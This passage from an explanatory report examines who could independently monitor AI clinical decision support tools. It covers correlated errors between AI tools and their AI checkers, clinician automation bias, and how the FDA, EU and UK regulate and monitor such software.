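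About 1.2% of the recommendations that pass without an alarm are wrong if the errors are unrelated, and 6% are wrong if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians review a random sample of cases on which both sides agree, since both may have made the same error. In this example, 100 such cases would contain about six errors instead of one, so a modest sample is enough to expose the problem, though rarer errors need a much larger one.

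### The same record, the same model, the same guideline

The simplest reason for a checker and an assistant to make the same error is that they read the same chart. Both would calculate 132 mg of enoxaparin for the 60 kg patient whose chart gives the weight in pounds. If half of each one's errors come from wrong chart entries that both rely on, and the rest are unrelated, the correlation between their errors is about 0.47. A second source for the weight, such as the scale on the ward, would help here, but a cleverer checker would not.

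The tool and its checker may also use the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many companies build their products. Buying the checker from another company only partly reduces the resulting risk of shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

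Product names are a poor guide to whether two models are independent. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the models.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in current models acting as judges. Each judge had to pick the better of two answers, and the researchers compared its choice with a trusted label. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time. However, their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as unrelated judges would. The researchers convert the correlation into an equivalent number of unrelated judges:

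Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

A hospital that pays for three judges therefore gets about as much evidence as one and a half independent judges would provide. This figure summarises lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

The tests were not clinical, and some of the correlation may come from mistakes in the labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong on that case. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately wrong labels barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges were already wrong more than a third of the time. A few wrong labels could change the correlation much more for judges that are wrong on only 8% of cases.

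The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small, freely available models, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. If these figures held for a tool that is wrong on 8% of cases, a small model would catch about 55% of the tool's errors and raise false alarms on 30% of all cases. Another leading model would catch about 40% of the errors, with false alarms on 3% of all cases. A hospital that replaces an accurate checker with a more independent but less accurate one may get more false alarms than its pharmacists can handle.

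Using a different kind of model may not be enough to make a checker independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models and another type of AI judge make correlated errors. It lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading of the criteria and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't separate them.

A shared guideline is the hardest cause of shared error to remove. If the developer, the checker and the reviewing pharmacist all apply the label's creatinine clearance cutoff of 30 mL/min for enoxaparin, they will agree about a patient at 31. If the cutoff is too low, all three will be wrong. Correcting this takes evidence about patient outcomes, not a new supplier, and treatment often obscures that evidence.

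### Dashboards, a hospital lab and a monitoring company

Hospitals already have several possible checkers, and none is independent on all four lines.

| Checker | Money and employment | Access to data | Technology | Freedom to report and to stop a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's dashboard | Developer pays | Whatever customers' systems send back | Developer chooses the measures | Developer decides what to show |
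| Mount Sinai's assurance lab | Hospital departments sponsor it | Hospital's own records | Its own tests of each tool | Makes recommendations to a governance team |
| Signal 1 | Hospitals are its customers | Connections that the hospital sets up | Separate software, with measures agreed with the hospital | Hospital sees the results and decides |
| Clinician | Usually paid by the hospital or clinic | The patient as well as the chart | Own judgment, after seeing the tool's answer | Can ignore a recommendation but rarely switch off the tool |

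A developer knows at once when it has changed its software, and it can compare all its customers, but it also chooses what to measure. The company deepc, which supplies hospitals with imaging AI, says in *Comprehensive Monitoring for End-to-End AI Safety* that it monitors every installation, partly by recording whether users accept or reject a result. Like the radiologists' reports on the bleed detector, that measure misses any error the radiologist accepts.

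Mount Sinai Health System in New York has what TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* calls an independent AI assurance lab. The lab tests higher-risk tools for performance, bias and possible harm before the hospital installs them, and monitors them afterwards. It is a serious and rare safeguard against vendors' exaggerated claims.

The lab's independence is weaker when Mount Sinai is the developer. About a third of the health system's more than 100 live AI uses come from its own staff. According to Mount Sinai, one of the lab's three sponsors is Digital and Technology Partners, a department that works on AI "from ideation to deployment and monitoring". A bad report on an in-house tool could embarrass that sponsor. The lab also works with startups and drug companies, which could create a conflict if one of them wanted to sell Mount Sinai a tool.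 None of this shows that the lab has softened a verdict.

Signal 1 sells a platform that lists a hospital's AI tools and monitors their performance. Inova Health, a Virginia health system, has about 70 AI features in use, with a dozen or more new ones each month, and had been tracking them in spreadsheets. Vendors supplied performance reports, but each covered a single product, so Inova couldn't easily compare them. Inova's chief data and AI officer told TechTarget that a standard set of measures now covers about 95% of what it takes to monitor a typical tool.

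A company like Signal 1 has no obvious reason to protect the makers of the tools. But its customer is the hospital, which has a large say in the checking, so its platform is better described as a way for hospitals to check themselves. Inova spent about ten months developing the platform with Signal 1, and NewYork-Presbyterian (2026) also helped design it. Healthcare Innovation's *How Inova Health Chose an AI Management Platform* (2026) describes guardrails tailored to each health system. Tailoring makes sense for thresholds that depend on local patients, but it also lets a hospital choose limits its tools already meet.

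Mount Sinai is still testing the platform. Business Wire's *Mount Sinai Health System Partners with Signal 1 to Strengthen AI Governance* announced the evaluation in June 2026. The assurance lab is starting with four very different technologies to see whether the platform can match the lab's existing checks with less work.

### The clinician as checker

Developers and hospitals often call the clinician the final safeguard. She has better access to data than any other checker, because she can examine the patient and notice what nobody entered in the chart. But her judgment may not be independent of the tool's, because she usually sees its answer before forming her own. People tend to accept automated advice even when other information contradicts it, which is called automation bias.

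In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
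|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Twelve of the system's 40 suggestions were wrong. The formula above gives a correlation of about 0.57 between the system's errors and those of inexperienced radiologists, and about 0.37 for very experienced ones. The inexperienced group was about as independent of the system as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were of one another.

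These figures don't transfer directly to a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the system was simulated. Radiologists who work with a real tool for months may also learn where it fails. The effect also varies with the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. When the AI marked something harmless, the share of scans rated as normal fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

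Training doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. That group's diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, accuracy on those fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of the physicians consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

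A warning from a second system can restore some of the lost scrutiny. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, set by three language models from different families. Their scores were 7.6 points higher than the other half's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the researchers had planted the errors, and the other three models would not necessarily make the same ones, so the light could still be green when all the models share a natural error.

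Evidence from live care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. In its analysis, the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help were barely distinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors kept thinking for themselves, though the trial didn't test what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

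A clinician is a much more independent checker if she writes down her own answer before seeing the tool's. This is practical for a sample of cases set aside for review, but doing it for every recommendation would use up most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

### What other fields do

Medicine has outside checks on laboratories, prescribing software and drugs.

| Check | Who runs it | How often | On what data | With what power |
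|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory proficiency testing | Programmes approved by the US health department | Usually three times a year | Five samples for each test | Repeated failure can end a laboratory's right to perform the test |
| Leapfrog's prescribing test | Leapfrog Group supplies it; hospital staff carry it out | Once a year | Test patients and drug orders | Public results, which employers can use to choose hospitals |
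| Trial data monitoring board | Outside clinicians and statisticians, usually appointed by the trial's sponsor | At planned points during the trial | Interim results for each treatment group | Recommends stopping or changing the trial |
| Drug safety surveillance | Regulators, with reports from companies, clinicians and patients | Continuously | Suspected side effects, plus insurance and hospital records | Warnings, changes to the label, withdrawal of the drug |

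Proficiency testing is the best model for independence. CMS, the agency that oversees US laboratories, explains the rules in *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024). An approved programme sends the samples, and the laboratory must treat them exactly as it treats patients' specimens, with the same staff, equipment and number of repeats. A director whose laboratory sends a sample to another laboratory to compare answers can lose the right to run any laboratory for two years. A laboratory that has to stop a test must pass two rounds in a row before it can resume.

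A laboratory chooses its proficiency testing programme and buys the samples, so it pays its own checker. This still works because the government approves the programmes, regulations set the grading criteria, CMS sees the scores, and a laboratory can't change programmes in its first year with one. Under similar conditions, a hospital could pay for a check on its dosing assistant without controlling the result.

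The laboratory programme's testing schedule wouldn't suit software. Three rounds of five samples a year provide 15 cases. A tool that gives unsafe advice 4% of the time has a 54% chance of passing all 15, and its vendor can replace the language model the day after a round. The test cases would also have to be kept secret from developers. When laboratories don't agree on a sample, the programme may leave it ungraded and give every laboratory an artificial score of 100%. That could happen often with open questions about puzzling patients.

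The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that presses hospitals for safer care on behalf of employers and other purchasers, already tests a form of CDS. According to its *Factsheet* (2026), hospital staff enter test patients and orders into their own prescribing system and report which warnings appeared. The system must warn about at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors to meet the standard. The test covers the software as the hospital has configured it, which matters because local edits caused many of the silent failures described earlier.

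In Leapfrog's test, the hospital enters the orders and reports the results itself, so a careless or dishonest answer could go unnoticed. A system can pass while missing four in ten of the test's errors. The test covers only adult and general hospitals that take part in Leapfrog's survey. An alert that works on test day can stop working the next day. The test measures whether a known warning appears, so it doesn't assess the advice a language model writes.

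A trial's data monitoring board has the best access to data. It can see results for each treatment group while the researchers and the sponsor remain blinded, and it can recommend stopping the trial early if patients are being harmed. The sponsor usually pays the members, but they should have no other stake in the outcome. Such a board needs a comparison group and a treatment that stays largely the same. Most decision support tools in routine use have no comparison group unless the hospital withholds some alerts at random, and results from before an update describe a different product. The board also disbands when the trial ends, which is when a tool would go into wider use.

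Drug safety surveillance continues after approval and covers whole populations, but it relies heavily on someone suspecting that a drug caused a problem. A rash after a new pill prompts that suspicion, whereas a nurse has nothing to report when a sepsis alert fails to appear. Regulators can also add up drug reports over a decade because a drug's active ingredient stays the same. Reports about a dosing assistant could be added up this way only if each one recorded the software version, which few clinicians would know.

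### The case for insiders

Strict independence also has drawbacks, because an outsider may not know that a hospital's enoxaparin alert depends on a dummy entry in the order list, or that a clinic's department code is about to change. At Clalit, staff traced the shift in LDH values to a new test kit because they could find out what their own laboratories had bought. Mount Sinai's chief digital transformation officer told TechTarget that a hospital needs its own strong evaluation team to know how tools work with its patients.

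Insiders can also act sooner. Vanderbilt's in-house system, described in Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*, shows staff the accuracy, fairness and drift of their AI tools in real time so that they can respond quickly. In the earlier example, the dosing assistant's unsafe rate doubled, adding 40 unsafe recommendations a week. About 500 of these could accumulate before an outside board that met every three months discussed the problem, whereas hospital staff could switch the assistant off the same afternoon they noticed it.

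That speed helps only after someone has noticed a fault. In Boston, insiders had full access to the amiodarone rule and the authority to fix it, but the fault lasted more than three years. Staff who know their hospital well can also explain problems away, because they can nearly always think of a harmless reason for a bad month.

Outside checkers should have to consult hospital staff, who know how the hospital works, but that knowledge doesn't justify letting the hospital control the verdict. The staff can run the daily monitoring and pause a tool without asking anyone. An outside checker can draw its own random sample from the complete log, including cases where the tool and the hospital's monitor agreed, and have clinicians grade the cases without seeing the tool's or the monitor's answers. The staff can explain any case in the sample, but they shouldn't be able to remove one.

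## Whether any independent check exists today

The claim that no independent check exists today means that no body independent of the developer and deployer both continuously checks the recommendations of CDS tools in use and can have a faulty tool corrected or withdrawn.

To disprove the claim that no independent check exists today, a body would have to be independent of both parties, keep checking after installation, examine the tool's actual recommendations rather than its maker's paperwork, and have the power to act. Several bodies meet two or three of these conditions. The search below covers the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, so a programme elsewhere could still disprove the claim.

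### The American exemption

The FDA is independent of developers and hospitals and can order a dangerous device off the market, but it regulates only medical devices. Since 2016 the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has not counted decision support as a device if it meets four criteria.

| To be exempt, the software must | Software that fails |
|---|---|
| Not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic device | A program that looks for bleeds on head scans |
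| Display, analyse or print medical information | A program that controls an infusion pump |
| Support a health professional or give one recommendations | An assistant that tells patients how much of a drug to take |
| Let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on it | A risk score whose inputs and weights are hidden |

The amiodarone reminder in Boston appears to meet all four criteria. It used the patient's chart to suggest a thyroid test to a doctor, and gave a reason the doctor could check. However, the fourth criterion relies on doctors having a recommendation whose basis they can examine, and they had none when the reminder stopped firing.

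The premise is more convincing when the doctor can see the dose. If she sees "80 mg every 12 hours" beside the patient's weight, kidney function and the label's dosing rule, she can find a mistake in a minute, though automation bias makes her less likely to look. But she can't tell from one patient whether the assistant's rate of unsafe recommendations has doubled since March.

The FDA revised its guidance on how it interprets the criteria in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options fell outside the exemption. The FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This means the software may still legally be a device, but the agency doesn't apply the device requirements to it.

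For a patient with a clot and a creatinine clearance of 25 mL/min, the enoxaparin label gives one schedule, so a dosing assistant that names only that schedule could now reach hospitals without FDA review. There are several defensible times to restart the drug after surgery, and an assistant that listed them might qualify for the exemption itself. It is less clear whether a language model can satisfy the fourth criterion, because it can always write out reasons, but they may not be what produced the answer.

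Software used for urgent decisions is less likely to be exempt from FDA device regulation, because a clinician in an emergency can't stop to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis. By then, hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's first sepsis model, which did not have FDA clearance.

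A developer decides for itself whether its tool meets the criteria for exemption, and it doesn't have to notify the FDA. So nobody has a complete list of exempt tools, let alone a record of how well they work.

### Adverse-event reports and planned changes

The FDA depends heavily on others to report problems with the software it does regulate. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. A hospital has 10 working days to report such a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or such an injury to the manufacturer. Individual doctors and patients can report problems but don't have to.

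This works for a pump that delivers ten times the programmed dose but, like drug safety reporting, works badly for a sepsis alert that fails to appear. A gradual decline in the tool's performance may not look like a malfunction either, since the tool was expected to miss some cases.

The reports also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the FDA's public database doesn't record how often each tool was used. Ten reports would be alarming for a tool that has made 1,000 recommendations but might not be for one that has made a million. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined reports on roughly 950 AI devices and concluded that the existing system is insufficient for assessing their safety.

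Beyond the reporting system, the FDA can order manufacturers of certain higher-risk devices to run surveillance studies, and it can order a recall when a device is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm. But the manufacturers run these studies themselves, and the FDA can order a recall only after someone has found the fault.

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before it changes its software in a way that could significantly affect safety. It can instead submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which describes the changes in advance, how the manufacturer will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first such plans to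 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

A plan for the dosing assistant might allow a retrained version if it gives a safe dose in at least 990 of 1,000 sealed test cases. The FDA would have agreed to this useful limit beforehand, but the developer would still run the test and decide whether the new version had passed.

Generative AI fits this scheme poorly. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that changes to foundation models, prompts and how a tool retrieves documents may be hard to specify in advance. If another company owns the foundation model, the developer may not choose when it changes.

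The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices did not establish an independent check. According to RAPS, the professional society for people who work in medical regulation, one group complained in its comments that the draft "encourages, but does not require" monitoring after a device reaches the market. The group also said the draft did not clearly outline mechanisms such as periodic reports or third-party audits.

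### What the FDA has asked since 2025

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The topics included performance measures, monitoring tools, data sources and the triggers for reassessing a device, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Comments closed on 1 December.

The FDA's reason for asking supports much of the claim. Law's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025) reports that manufacturers evaluate many AI devices mainly on old records or fixed benchmarks. The FDA said these methods establish a baseline but aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It also wanted strategies for finding drift, which RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes as detecting changes in both inputs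 and outputs.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The agency says on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. It also leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

The FDA's discussion paper rates a function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting a patient's basal insulin ranks high even if the software only provides information. A blood thinner assistant would presumably rank near the insulin adviser. One proposed set of tests covers dosing by weight and kidney function,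 unit conversions and implausible values, which the assistant gets wrong in the examples above.

For the period after a device reaches the market, the FDA suggests three kinds of monitoring.

| Option | For the dosing assistant | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic re-benchmarking | The developer repeats the tests from before approval and compares the results with the original thresholds | New kinds of patient, or new faults in hospital charts |
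| Review of a sample | Independent clinicians grade real questions and answers | Rare errors, if the sample is small |
| Drift monitoring | Software looks for a decline in performance | Errors that were there from the start |

The second option comes closest to an independent check. How close it comes depends on who draws the sample, who pays the clinicians and what happens after a bad result. The FDA has settled none of this. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is asking how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and standards bodies. It is also considering whether qualified third parties could run parts of the testing before approval or maintain the test cases.

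Question 20 is whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Hall Render notes the FDA's caveat that these agents would need evaluation too. The agency already has a principle for testing before approval that might carry over to monitoring. The experts who grade a device should be independent of its sponsor and of the company behind the foundation model. Innolitics quotes the paper as saying that this principle "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM." Separate ownership wouldn't ensure technical independence, because LLM judges from competing companies often err together.

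### Less proof before, more checking after

The FDA's most consequential question is whether it could accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before approval if the manufacturer monitored the device more thoroughly afterwards.

Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions and would benefit from a faster route, argues strongly for this. A study before approval tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring can find failures nobody could have predicted. The firm has proposed rerunning a device every night on synthetic cases, with a language model supplying the correct answers. That could expose a vendor's unannounced model update by the next morning, an advantage over a weekly sample. It would miss a fault in the hospital's actual charts unless the synthetic cases contained the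 same fault.

The value of the trade depends on how many cases are reviewed afterwards. Suppose a developer tests the dosing assistant on 100 cases instead of 300 and finds no unsafe answer. By the rule of three, the unsafe rate could plausibly be as high as 3% rather than 1%. At 2,000 recommendations a week, that raises the plausible maximum from 20 unsafe recommendations to 60.

A CUSUM chart designed to distinguish a 3% rate of unsafe recommendations from a 1% rate, with an alarm threshold of 4, needs about 260 reviewed cases on average to detect the higher rate. If clinicians review 20 cases a week, that takes 13 weeks, and the assistant makes about 520 more unsafe recommendations in that time than it would have at 1%. At 100 reviews a week, detection takes under three weeks and the excess is about 100. The developer runs 200 fewer test cases either way. A regulator that accepted the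 smaller study without setting the number of weekly reviews would shift the risk to patients.

The FDA may not make the trade. Lenz, a regulatory expert who writes for the FDA Law Blog, recalls that the agency has offered something similar in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to follow through. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), she adds that the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority. Current quality rules require manufacturers to verify a device again after a design change, but a generative tool's performance can drift without any such change. *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, goes further, saying the whole approach would almost certainly require changes to the statute.

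Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, its action plan in 2021, and its main guidance documents years later.

Few products would currently be affected. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics counts one clearance, for UpDoc in December 2025, but describes it as a language model that conducts the conversation around a fixed clinical protocol, so the two sources may differ only in what they count as regulated use of generative AI. More tools are outside the FDA's reach, and Arnold & Porter confirms that the discussion paper leaves the exemption for decision support unchanged.

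### What industry, hospitals and doctors want

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they pull in different directions.

AdvaMed, which represents device makers, told the FDA in response to the 2025 request that existing quality rules already contain "robust mechanisms" for validation and surveillance. According to MedTech Dive, it also warned that duplicative or prescriptive monitoring requirements could undermine both patient safety and innovation. AdvaMed wants requirements to depend on each device's risk because it believes no single monitoring method suits every device.

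The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two risk ratings to decide how much evidence and monitoring a device needs. The Chamber objects to sharp category lines because manufacturers would design products to fall on the convenient side instead of reducing the risk. It also wants the FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. The objection to sharp lines is good, and the enoxaparin cutoff at 30 mL/min has the same flaw. But writing the standards with industry creates the same conflict of interest as letting developers help set thresholds.

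Hospitals partly agree with the device makers. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association wants the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and address the shortage of infrastructure and money, especially in rural hospitals and those serving poorer patients.

The argument for stricter rules is partly about who is responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because, the groups say, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is reasonable as a rule about liability, since a hospital can't inspect a vendor's model. But if it also decided who checks the devices, the judgment would be left to the party with the most to lose from a bad result.

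After a 2024 FDA meeting on generative AI, the American College of Radiology told the agency that its regulatory pathways needed updating, while AdvaMed considered them sufficient, RAPS reported. In 2026, the AMA adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians rather than decide on its own, and its use in patient care should involve transparency, accountability and physician oversight. This keeps a person responsible for each decision, but the physician would still need someone else to tell her if the tool's performance had declined across hundreds of patients.

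The Consumer Technology Association acknowledges in its letter to the FDA that there are few established protocols for who should monitor generative AI tools in health care and how. It still asks the agency to avoid burdensome mandates and to work through partnerships with developers and health care organisations.

### Disclosure, accreditation and two California bills

HTI-1, a regulation from the federal office that certifies health record software, covers tools the FDA exempts. Since January 2025, it has required certified products to let users see 31 facts about each predictive tool the record supplier provides. These include the data used to develop the model, how it performed in outside tests, and the method and frequency of monitoring its validity.

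A hospital that had this information for Epic's first sepsis model could have asked better questions before switching it on. But the developer fills in the fields, and the software may show some of them, including results on local patients, as unavailable. HTI-1 also sets no minimum level of performance and creates no outside checker. In December 2025, the office proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a deregulatory package called HTI-5. Removing them would make an outside checker's work harder.

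The Joint Commission inspects hospitals and can withdraw accreditation, so it has more leverage over them than any disclosure rule. In September 2025 it published guidance on responsible AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance advises hospitals to monitor the quality of their tools and to report AI safety events confidentially, with identifying details removed.

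The guidance is voluntary. It also leaves monitoring to the hospital, so an inspector who followed it would look for a monitoring policy and wouldn't recheck the assistant's doses. Confidential reports could still be valuable, because several hospitals may each have seen one odd recommendation from the same vendor.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Such an organisation could specialise in health care and revoke certificates, so it would be closer to an independent checker than anything in federal law. But certification would be voluntary, and revoking a certificate would not by itself remove a tool from a hospital.

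AB 1405, also from 2025, would require people who audit AI systems to register with the state and observe limits on conflicts of interest. It could cover auditors of clinical software, but it doesn't require developers or hospitals to commission audits. If another law did, rules like these would help keep the auditors financially independent.

The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry is a better counterexample than either bill. It collects data on imaging AI in use at participating sites and lets those sites compare performance. It tracks actual results, it continues after installation, and the college didn't build the products. It doesn't refute the claim, because participation is voluntary, it covers only imaging, and the college has no authority to withdraw a product.

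### Europe: the manufacturer watches, and others watch the manufacturer

The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk levels, and software whose errors could cause death is class III. Manufacturers of software in class IIa or above need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices.

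The manufacturer must collect data on its product throughout the product's life and act on what it finds. It must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for a death or a serious public health threat. It must also report a significant increase in incidents that are not individually serious. American reporting rules handle such increases less directly. An authority could therefore learn of a rise in minor dosing errors before a patient bled to death, provided someone had recognised the errors.

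Notified bodies are the best European candidates for an independent check. They audit manufacturers at least once a year, make unannounced visits at least once every five years, and can suspend or withdraw a certificate. The manufacturer chooses its notified body and pays it, as an American laboratory does with its proficiency programme. Notified bodies mostly audit the quality system and technical files rather than grade the product's answers. A vendor could change the assistant's language model after one annual audit, and hospitals could use the new version for thousands of patients before the next audit.

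Some software hasn't yet needed to go through a notified body. Transitional rules allow certain products from before 2021 to stay on the market under their older, often self-declared status until the end of 2028, as long as their makers don't change them significantly. Hospitals that write software for their own patients can also largely check it themselves, without a notified body, if they meet conditions such as reviewing experience from clinical use.

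The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in devices that need assessment by a notified body. Article 72 requires the provider, the Act's term for the developer, to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its logs for at least six months. Deployers who have reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

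Those logs could be very useful to an outside checker. The Act gives market authorities access to documentation and, under certain conditions, to source code, but it doesn't require them to sample recommendations continuously. It leaves routine checking to the two parties that an outside checker is supposed to be independent of.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, has also postponed the duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The device regulation applies in the meantime.

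### Britain: a safety officer, a reporting scheme and a test bed

In England, a hospital that introduces health software must follow DCB0160, an NHS standard for managing clinical risk. The hospital appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. It keeps a log of hazards, writes a safety case explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable, and revisits both when the software changes. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers the manufacturer.

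DCB0160 improves on American practice by applying whether or not the software is a medical device. Under such a standard, the enoxaparin order form in Oregon would have needed a hazard log, and a good safety officer might have recorded the risk that the dummy entry would disappear from the order list. But the officer works for the deployer, so the check is not independent. The standard also depends on people knowing that the software has changed, and in several of the malfunctions nobody knew.

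The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices across the UK and can order one off the market. Anyone, including patients, can report a suspected problem with a device, including software, through its Yellow Card scheme. Manufacturers in Great Britain have had more detailed surveillance duties since June 2025. Like the FDA, the MHRA is independent and has real power, but it learns of most faults from others. The classification rules Britain inherited from the EU put much decision software in the lowest class, which manufacturers certify themselves.

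The MHRA's AI Airlock is a test bed where the agency works with developers and the NHS on products that are hard to regulate under existing rules. Its pilot included a monitoring service from the company Newton's Tree that looks for declining performance in hospital AI. This is the closest the MHRA has come to testing continuous checks. But the Airlock accepts only a few products for a limited time, to learn how to regulate them, and it does not check tools in ordinary use elsewhere in the NHS.

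In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend a new framework. It took evidence on how to keep patients safe as AI changes after approval and how to divide responsibility among regulators, companies, health organisations and individuals. Its recommendations are advisory and can't create an independent checker until the MHRA or Parliament acts on them.

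### The candidates compared

Judging by these laws and programmes, none of the three jurisdictions has an independent, continuous check that can stop a tool from being used. That conclusion is weakest for imaging, where a professional registry already examines results from live care, and strongest for alerts that hospitals write themselves. Regulators can withdraw a device but don't continuously measure its recommendations. The organisations that do measure them either have a stake in the tool or can't make anyone stop using it.

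| Who checks | Independent of developer and deployer? | Continuous? | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Yes | No; it relies mainly on reports and inspections | Can order a recall, but only of regulated devices |
| Manufacturer under EU or UK device law | No | Required to be | Can correct or withdraw its product |
| EU notified body | Partly; the manufacturer chooses and pays it | No; audits at least once a year | Can suspend or withdraw a certificate |
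| National device authorities in the EU, and the MHRA | Yes | They receive reports continuously but don't measure performance | Can restrict or withdraw a device |
| Hospital under DCB0160 or AI Act Article 26 | No | Partly; Article 26 isn't yet in force for medical devices | Can stop using the tool |
| Joint Commission | Partly; hospitals pay for accreditation | No; periodic inspections | Can withdraw accreditation, but its AI guidance is voluntary |
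| Leapfrog's prescribing test | Partly; hospital staff carry it out | No; once a year | Publishes results |
| American College of Radiology's registry | Largely; its members use the tools | Yes, at participating sites, for imaging only | None over the product |
| FDA's proposed review by independent clinicians | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

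## The records, money and legal protection a checker would need

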